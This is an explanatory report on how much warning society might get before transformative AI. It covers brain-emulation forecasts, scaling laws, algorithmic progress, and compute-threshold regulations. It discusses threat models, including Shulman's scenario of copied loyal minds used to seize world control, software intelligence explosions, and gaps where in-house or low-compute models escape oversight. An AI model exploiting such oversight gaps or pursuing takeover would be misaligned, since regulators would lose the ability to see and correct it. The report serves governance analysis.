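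Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 better GPUs, and would still run slowly because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $600 million. That is a lot for a neuroscience laboratory, but AI companies spend far more. More detailed neurons would need more computing, and nobody yet knows how detailed they have to be.

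### Why does the last component matter?

Hanson argued that the transition to a world with emulations would be more or less sudden depending on which of the three requirements is met last.

Suppose computing power is the last piece needed for brain emulation. Researchers would already have scans and working cell models, so they could emulate a fly, then a mouse, then perhaps a monkey, as computers got cheaper. Everyone could see that the method worked and estimate when a human brain would be affordable. The first human emulation might cost a billion dollars and have little commercial use. If computing costs halved every two years, the price would take another twenty years to fall to a million.

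Suppose the cell models come last, after laboratories have scanned brains and data centres have filled with chips. If an emulation needs 20,000 GPUs, a company with a million of them could start fifty emulations the week the models worked, and more if the final advance also meant that each emulation needed fewer GPUs. People worry about the same hardware overhang with AI.

A half-finished emulation may also be of little use to an employer. Hanson's *Why Age of Em Will Happen* calls emulation "an all-or-nothing tech" and predicts that, once it works, it would quickly displace almost all human workers. Outsiders would then have few early products whose sales they could use to judge the technology's progress.

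### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate which component would come last. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and looks at the spread of results. In each run, an emulation arrived once a project could afford enough computing power, a scanner could capture a human brain, and neuroscientists could turn the scan into a working model. He made the following assumptions:

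- **Detail.** The model drew the level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons. More detail required more computing power.
- **Budget.** A project could spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale.
- **Hardware.** Computing power per dollar followed an S-shaped curve that eventually levelled off. Sandberg fitted a new curve in each run to a random resample of historical data.
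- **Scanning.** Serious work began at some point in the next 30 years and then took about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
- **Neuroscience.** Work began at the same time as scanning but had a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg assumed that the problem had a solution.

He ran the model 100,000 times. In a fifth of the runs, no emulation arrived because hardware levelled off too soon. In the others, the median arrival date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of an emulation before 2040 was 2.4 per cent.

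When Sandberg used a different set of hardware data, the median hardly changed, moving to 2059. The last component changed much more.

| Last to arrive | Main hardware data | Other hardware data | What Sandberg expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 32% | Plenty of warning from emulations of small animals |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A possible breakthrough after years of apparent failure |
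| Scanning | 8% | 17% | A few scanned people might be the templates for many copies |

With the other data, computing power grew sooner but levelled off lower. Sufficient hardware therefore tended to arrive either early or never, and 51 per cent of runs never produced an emulation. Sandberg also tried a plain exponential curve, which rose more slowly. This moved the median arrival to 2115, and hardware was usually the last requirement to be met.

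Sandberg also used the model to estimate how many emulations $1 million of computing could run on the day the technology arrived. He chose that sum because it is roughly the price at which an emulation could compete with a human worker. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, the estimate was between a thousandth of an emulation and one. When something else was last, the most typical half of scenarios stayed below 1,000 emulations, but the most extreme tenth reached 10¹⁶, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those.

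Energy use might give outsiders another clue. Most of the emulations in the model used far more power than a biological brain, and a few would have needed more than the world's electricity production. A project that needed its own power stations would be very hard to hide. But this clue, too, is mainly useful if hardware is the last requirement to be met. If neuroscience comes last, computers might by then be efficient enough to run an emulation on very little power.

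All of these dates come from a 2014 forecast, which Sandberg said needed "a great deal of salt" because he had guessed many of the inputs. The disagreement between the two datasets is more informative than either median, because it means an observer could be fairly confident about the decade in which emulation would arrive and still not know whether to expect long, visible progress or a surprise.

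Progress since 2014 makes a surprise more likely. If very simple neuron models are good enough, 20,000 GPUs already fit within Sandberg's range of budgets, so hardware will not be the last requirement to be met. It could still be the last if an emulation has to track individual molecules, but people will only learn how much detail is needed by doing much of the neuroscience. Companies are also buying huge numbers of chips for AI, which emulation projects could use after a late breakthrough in neuroscience.

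### Hidden bottlenecks

Alstott's *Will We Hit a Wall?* argues that most forecasts of emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it needs. An overlooked technology may develop slowly and hold up the rest. Suppose each technology has a 90 per cent chance of being ready by 2060, independently of the others. The chance that all are ready by then is 73 per cent if emulation needs three technologies and 35 per cent if it needs ten.

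Sandberg's model left out what are now the two main obstacles, memory and traffic between chips. It counted only processing speed, because he thought computers would very likely have enough storage many years before they were fast enough. But on the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse brain, one of the newest GPUs can do the arithmetic, while holding the data would take four to seven of them.

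A hidden bottleneck makes emulation arrive later than people expect, which can produce a long false alarm. If the scans and computers are ready and nothing happens for fifteen years, governments may stop paying attention shortly before someone removes the last obstacle. Alstott is fairly optimistic that forecasters can find bottlenecks in advance, even from noisy forecasts, if they map the whole network of technologies in detail. Funders could also use such a map to see which technology is holding up the others.

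### Would it be safer for emulation to come first?

Poor warning would matter less if emulations were safe when they arrived. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research happens. They think emulation is broadly safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This argument has weakened since 2014 because every year of chip production makes a gradual start less likely.

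They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them. Many people's scans would then be ready when the models began to work, so the first population of emulations would be larger, which might prevent a few scanned individuals from dominating. But neuroscience would then come last, which is the order that gives the least warning. People who want a varied first population would therefore fund the research in the opposite order from people who want a long warning.

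Computer security also affects how safe emulation would be. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, and in that case they tentatively recommend open research and open software. If computing power is easy to steal, they expect emulation to be more destabilising, and openness could make things worse.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with AI that programmers design from scratch and with brain-inspired AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person. Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-inspired AI is the most dangerous, because it would be as messy as a brain but would not come with human compassion. An emulation would also be messy but would inherit the scanned person's values. Eth adds that brains tolerate small errors,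 that psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies, and that very rapid self-improvement would be harder for an emulation than for a designed AI.

Eth and Bostrom disagree about whether emulation should come before designed AI. Bostrom mainly worries that even if emulation comes first, people will have to survive a second upheaval when designed AI arrives, because designed AI will eventually be more powerful. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, the AI researcher Anna Salamon likewise says emulation is not a stable resting point, though it may help people build safe AI.

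Suppose designed AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if it comes first, and emulation carries a 10 per cent risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if emulations reduce the later risk from AI below about 22 per cent. At that level, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in both transitions is 0.9 × 0.78, or about 70 per cent, the same as with AI first. These figures are invented, but with any figures, emulation first is safer only if it reduces the risk from AI by enough to offset the risk it adds.

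Eth thinks it would. People could choose unusually wise and ethical candidates to scan, and with enough hardware the emulations could think much faster than biological humans. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that they might typically run about 1,000 times faster. The Fudan simulation would have to run about 120,000 times faster to reach that speed, so the first emulations may be no quicker than the people they copy. Eth concedes that if companies choose whom to scan, they may favor profitable workers over ethical ones, and that stiff competition could lead them to neglect safety when they build AI.

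Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first emulations will probably be generic and lack any one person's memories and personality. Nobody could then vouch for an emulation by vouching for the person it was copied from. This is also a difficulty for Eth's argument, although Schons doesn't present it as one. Eth places generic brain simulations somewhere between emulation and brain-inspired AI, which puts them closer to the route he considers most dangerous.

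Even a faithful copy of a trustworthy person could be dangerous, depending on who controls it. In comments on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Shulman imagines a government that develops emulation in a secret national project. It scans only loyal experts, tests copies to destruction, regularly restores them from saved versions so that their loyalties don't drift, and uses millions of them to take control of the world. Hanson thinks this is far-fetched. He expects profit-seeking companies to choose people who stay sane and earn high wages, expects technical information to leak to rivals, and points out that even twins fight. But his reply depends on companies being in charge, and Shulman doubts that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to them.

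### What if research stops halfway?

Research towards emulation could speed up dangerous AI without ever producing an emulation. Opponents point out that scientists will understand some parts of the brain long before others. They might, for example, learn how the cortex learns before they understand the circuits behind sympathy. An AI company could then use the learning method, fill the gaps by training on its own data, and build a powerful system without any person's values. On this view, the research does harm until it is nearly finished, and most projects never get that far. Testing on animals first doesn't avoid the problem, because someone could build and train an enlarged version of the mouse cortex.

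This would also defeat the purpose of having a good measure. A government that saw a project had scanned 5 per cent of a human brain might conclude that it had decades left, while an AI company was already using what the project had learned.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* is more reassuring. It reports that the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Sandberg concluded in a discussion that emulation research may not help AI research very much, since it might not reveal the advances AI developers need. That is plausible if a project copies a brain's details without understanding them. But the current plan for large brains is to learn general rules that connect a neuron's structure to its behaviour, which requires more understanding than copying alone.

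Supporters of connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, defend it on narrower grounds. They argue that a wiring map is a snapshot and shows little about how a brain learns, which is what an AI developer would most want to know. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so a map would add little there. They know much less about older regions such as the hypothalamus, where many small, specialised groups of neurons produce innate drives. A map could show which groups matter most. If researchers understood how those drives make people kind, they might be able to give an AI similar motives. AI companies don't need that knowledge to make their systems more capable.

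Opponents reply that a whole-brain map includes the cortex, and that publishing it would make partial emulations easier to build. The two sides disagree mostly about how much AI developers could still learn from the cortex. But the defence applies only to mapping, and some supporters of connectomics agree that a full emulation project would probably do harm. Their argument therefore doesn't support the plan to put emulation first.

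AI companies may be advancing so fast without neuroscience that emulation research would hardly speed them up. In that case, AI will probably arrive before emulation and the plan fails anyway. If governments stopped AI research to give emulation time, emulation laboratories would be among the few places still producing new ideas about how intelligence works, so the risk of spillover into AI would matter far more.

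Eth accepts the danger and supports emulation research only where it speeds up emulation more than it speeds up brain-inspired AI. He recommends work on nanoscale probes that could observe synapses in living brains, because he thinks emulation is unlikely to succeed without them. But he also says the probes would help with brain-inspired AI, so his recommendation depends on them helping emulation more, which would be very hard to measure.

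### Would emulation arrive in time?

Emulation can make the arrival of human-level AI safer only if emulation comes first or very soon afterwards. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrive. That forecast now looks wrong, because nobody has fully emulated even a worm's nervous system, and AI models are already finding flaws in the mathematics of internet security.

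Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the end of the century. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation could reduce the risks from AI, but the speed of AI development has made him less certain that it can.

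AI could speed up the neuroscience, though probably not enough. Software can do the proofreading, but Schons doubts that AI will greatly shorten the steps that involve handling tissue, because chemistry and physics limit their speed. Sceptics writing in 2026 estimate that even with superintelligent help, a human emulation would take at least about a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and a careful team would want to emulate at least a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. By then, people would already have faced most of the decisions that emulations were supposed to help with.

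The sceptics also doubt that early emulations would be worth running. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at full human speed, it would cost 200 times as much as an expert who charges $200 an hour. In the 2008 exchange, Hanson expected engineers to find efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude fairly easily. A thousandfold gain would bring the price down to $40 an hour. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody could make an emulation that much more efficient without understanding how it works, and that anyone who did could also make it smarter. The emulation would then no longer be a faithful copy of a person people had reason to trust.

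If governments stopped advanced AI development for 25 years, emulation might arrive during the halt, even on something close to Schons's dates. But a halt with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have only a 28 per cent chance of lasting that long. More money could shorten the wait for emulation, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, but the extra money would also bring forward any spillover from emulation research into AI.

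Schons thinks emulating a small brain would cost about $100 million. A successful fly or fish emulation would show which biological details matter, and therefore how much computing a human emulation would need. Forecasters could then predict much more accurately which component will come last.

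## How closely does computing power track what AI can do?

If emulation comes too late to replace present-day AI, people who want warning will have to get it by tracking the AI that companies are building now. Computing power is the easiest part of that AI to measure, because hundreds of thousands of chips in one place need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

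Training compute, the number of operations used to train a single model, has the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler listed, and European and Californian lawmakers have based rules on it. But it can serve as a warning only if it has a regular relationship to what models can do.

### Scaling laws

The best-known evidence for such a relationship comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a later attempt to replicate the work, give it as:

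**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

- *L* is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.
- *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* and *α* are constants that describe how much a larger network helps. *B* and *β* do the same for more text. Researchers estimate all four, and *E*, from the models they have trained.

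A second rule relates these quantities to training compute, *C*, measured in FLOP: C ≈ 6ND. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Hoffmann's team used their results to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 850 times as much.

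For a fixed *C*, loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Because *α* and *β* are similar, developers with a hundred times more compute should train a network about ten times larger on about ten times more text. If developers keep to these proportions, the avoidable loss, *L* − *E*, falls as a power of compute. Hoffmann's exponent was 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens, and measured an exponent of 0.093, which means ten times the compute removes only 19 per cent.

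Developers often don't follow the recipe. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much compute as Chinchilla, but its network was four times larger and trained on a quarter of the text, and it performed worse. Companies now tend to use smaller networks and more text than the recipe calls for, because small networks are cheaper to run. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would use the same training compute as Chinchilla. It would have a higher loss but cost a tenth as much to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimate that leading models use up to a hundred times as much text as the recipe calls for, as in this example.

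### How fast do methods improve?

The formula describes one set of methods. Better methods reach the same ability with less compute, and the warning-time model requires the rate of this reduction, *a*.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to past language models and estimated that the compute required to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The fit wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

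Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, and assumed that:

**ability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here *b* stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same generation share methods and data but differ in size, so comparing them shows how much compute alone contributes. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But the estimate of *k* used only twelve models, and depending on the generation used, the yearly reduction in compute ranged from almost none to fiftyfold.

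Comparing individual models can give badly wrong estimates of how quickly training efficiency improves. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies much more likely had different methods all along than made a fivefold improvement in one month, a rate that would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year.

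In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, gives a best guess that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year when all kinds of training are included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He finds this hard to reconcile with the models' designs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies a gain of about a millionfold, but their designs don't look that different.

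Better training text explains part of the savings in computing power. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of the best-known public training recipe and public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, less than the 44 you would get by multiplying the two. That is only 1.57-fold a year, though the experiment left out text written by other models, and some improvements may not show up in models this small.

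### Gains that appear only in large models

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether scale could explain the rest. They started with a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the modern components cut compute by less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

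The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose avoidable loss falls with compute C as C^(−p) for an old method and as C^(−q) for a new one, where *q* is larger. The new method then reduces the compute needed by a factor that grows as C^(1−p/q). If *p* is three-quarters of *q*, that factor becomes ten times larger whenever compute rises 10,000-fold, about as much as training compute for leading models has grown since 2020.

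Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to early transformers cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between parameters and training text, as Hoffmann's team recommended, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain since 2012 on a logarithmic scale. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to 3,360-fold, about 6.5 times less than the older estimate of 22,000-fold. Because the savings from the two main changes grow with model size, a company could discover nothing for several years and still appear to be improving its methods by building larger models.

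| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit to past models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability scale and three Llama generations | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | Sensitive to the fitted exponents |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, not extrapolated | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
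| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Judgement from several studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Ho's includes later stages of training, for example, while Gundlach's covers only pretraining. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold a year, an alarm set at a tenth of the dangerous level gives about seven months of warning (ln 10 / (ln 5 + ln 10) years). Using Ho's range for methods, the warning is five to twelve months.

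Growth in training compute may slow. According to Epoch AI, about a third of it since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and if developers stop lengthening them, growth could fall after 2027. Slower growth would give more warning. If most improvements in methods depend on larger models, those improvements would slow too, adding to the warning. For the same reason, a freeze on training compute could provide more time than the 2.1 years in the earlier example, which assumed that methods would keep improving threefold a year regardless.

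This would also make compute a better indicator, because the companies with the most chips would see the biggest gains. A small project might not recognise a valuable idea, since it could look unimpressive in a small model. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, from LSTMs trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to models trained with more than 10²². Ho adds that models improved over the year before he wrote although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale.

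### More ability from the same pretraining

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, announced in September 2024, to reason at length before answering. An essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compares o1 with GPT-4o, its probable starting point. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

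SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o3 and GPT-5, so for 18 months its gains came entirely from later training. Anyone watching only for larger pretraining runs would have missed these gains. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

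Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. A gain of that size is enough to eliminate all the warning in the earlier example.

Counting the operations used for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining helps, but one operation of reinforcement learning can be worth many of pretraining, though this advantage may shrink. When developers used very little computing power for reinforcement learning, they could increase it tenfold every few months. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and growth from that level is expensive. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, thinks Grok 4 gained little from the extra reinforcement learning, though he calls the evidence inconclusive.

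Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, focuses mainly on *inference compute*, the computing a model uses when it works on a task. He cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining, although the benefit often levels off after a few such increases. Extra inference helps most on long problems and on problems whose answers people can check, such as mathematics and programming. If the alarm goes off for a model with a tenth of the dangerous amount of training compute, a user who pays for roughly ten to a hundred times more inference might get the dangerous ability immediately on these kinds of tasks.

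The need for more inference compute also limits how widely people can use the ability. If a model needs a hundred times more inference compute for each task, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers for a while. Policymakers could then see demonstrations, and safety researchers could study the systems, before these systems transformed the economy. That would be useful warning, but it would come from watching what models do, because measuring training compute would not reveal it.

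Outsiders would learn less if companies used the extra inference during development. A company can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to produce the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. Ord warns that policymakers might then know less about the most capable systems, which could remain inside the company.

Small models can also learn from large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. Judged only by the compute used in its own training, such a model would look harmless. The company's total compute would include the teacher's training, but that total is hard to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest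 went into experiments, whose results outsiders may never see.

### What if software is the last thing to arrive?

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the claim that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. In a summary of the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg notes that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Perhaps AI needed rare insights and experiments that had to be done one after another. If so, ten times as many researchers would probably not make progress ten times as fast.

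They concluded that if hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its makers can afford, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the constraint, they expected a hardware overhang and a sudden transition. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

Sandberg suggested keeping institutions ready for a late breakthrough, but doubted that anyone would maintain expensive protections against something that seemed unlikely. The alternative was to bring about a different transition sooner, for example by speeding up brain emulation. He thought that any spillover from emulation research into AI would be relatively good in this scenario, because AI would arrive while computing power was still scarce.

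Current AI fits the hardware side of the argument better, because the leading companies train their models on huge numbers of chips. But once training ends, those chips can run many copies of the model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so the compute used to train Chinchilla could generate three times as many tokens as Chinchilla was trained on. If training had lasted 90 days, the same chips at the same efficiency could then run about 54,000 copies, each generating ten tokens a second.

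Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company that suddenly had a much better model might be able to rent or buy some of the rest.

### Would a shortage of compute hold back AI researchers?

The modern version of the software-limited scenario is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI methods, the better methods produce more capable systems, and progress accelerates without additional chips. Compute would then stop being a leading indicator of what AI can do.

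Cunningham and colleagues work out when such an acceleration would sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed one:

1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives a value of 1.
2. **The help from better AI.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index. Nobody has measured it well.
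3. **The gain from efficiency.** The index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

One more point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, its staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit, but also that the benefit per point is increasing.

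This result depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Using Ho's figure of tenfold a year instead of threefold raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would exceed it. However, if much of the measured improvement came from training larger models, less of it was due to researchers and the return is lower. Taking both points into account, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, because he expects compute to be a strong constraint.

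AI systems doing research would need chips to run on, to conduct experiments and to train the next model. The need for chips for experiments has received the most attention. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their main model suggests that research labour can readily substitute for compute, so a shortage of chips need not stop AI progress from accelerating. But they warn that compute could still be a constraint if progress depends on experiments as large as the leading training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

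There are practical reasons to expect large experiments to matter. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes that look good in small models fail in large ones. An automated laboratory might produce thousands of promising ideas but have too few chips to test which ones work. Training compute could also be a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute, so AI researchers could invent excellent methods that nobody could use until more chips arrived.

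Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance compute won't slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects scarce data to slow an explosion but not stop it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed and says the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level.

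If large experiments and training runs remain necessary, outsiders will still be able to see much of the acceleration coming, because companies will have to build data centres for it. If large runs stop being necessary, outsiders will need to know how companies use the chips they already have. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which a count of its chips would not have shown. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research. They want companies to publish it, along with their spending on experiments and the compute behind each new model.

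## What have rules based on computing power caught and missed?

Since October 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have used training compute to decide which AI developers must give the government information. They set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in the American rules and 10²⁵ in the European Union's. All of these rules rely on developers to count their own operations.

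### What do regulators learn, and when?

President Biden set the first threshold in an executive order of 30 October 2023. Anyone training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the work, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of its top speed.

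This rule could have given the earliest warning of any so far, because officials would have known about both the plans and the machines. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its regulations for regular reporting.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers can be expected to give early notice because training takes considerable planning and they allocate computing power before they start.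 A company planning a three-month run might have to notify the Commission almost three months before the model is finished.

The two-week allowance matters more as data centres grow. A company using all of a data centre the size of Colossus 2, at 40 per cent of top speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five hours and 10²⁶ in about two days. It could decide on a run of either size, finish it and have more than a week left to notify the Commission.

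The European Commission says it can also look beyond compute and designate other models as posing systemic risk, based on what they can do, how many people use them or which tools they can access. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act's definition leaves out models that developers use only for research, development and prototyping before release, so a company could argue that a powerful model it keeps in-house is exempt.

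California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts reinforcement learning and other later training toward that total, as well as the original run. Someone who starts training such a model immediately becomes a "frontier developer" but does not have to tell the state it has started. The developer must publish a report on the model by the time of release. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their safety procedures and summarise their risk assessments.

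The most useful part of SB 53 for early warning requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but only after it exists and only if the company's own assessment identifies the danger.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the threshold and much of the wording of California's law. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also bars large developers from developing or operating a covered model in the state until they have filed a statement naming their owners and contacts. State officials will therefore know who is building such models, but the statement does not have to describe a planned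 training run. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a similar law.

| Rule | Threshold | What officials learn | When they learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Training plans, security, test results, large clusters | Before and during training |
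| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | That a model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of the developer knowing, which may be before training |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Risk assessments and serious incidents | At release, quarterly for internal use, and within 15 days of discovering an incident |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | The same, plus owners and contacts | Owners before development, incidents within 72 hours, the rest as in California |

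### The Claude models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less than that amount. He thought outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic needed, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese press report. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI's growing role in research to speed up that progress.

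McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up post that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. So the models are below California's threshold even though the state's count includes this later training.

McCandlish did not name the models or give their totals, so outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's most capable ones are among them. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that several Opus models were below 10²⁶ and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models were above it. If he is right, California's threshold still catches the best models but misses some that are nearly as capable.

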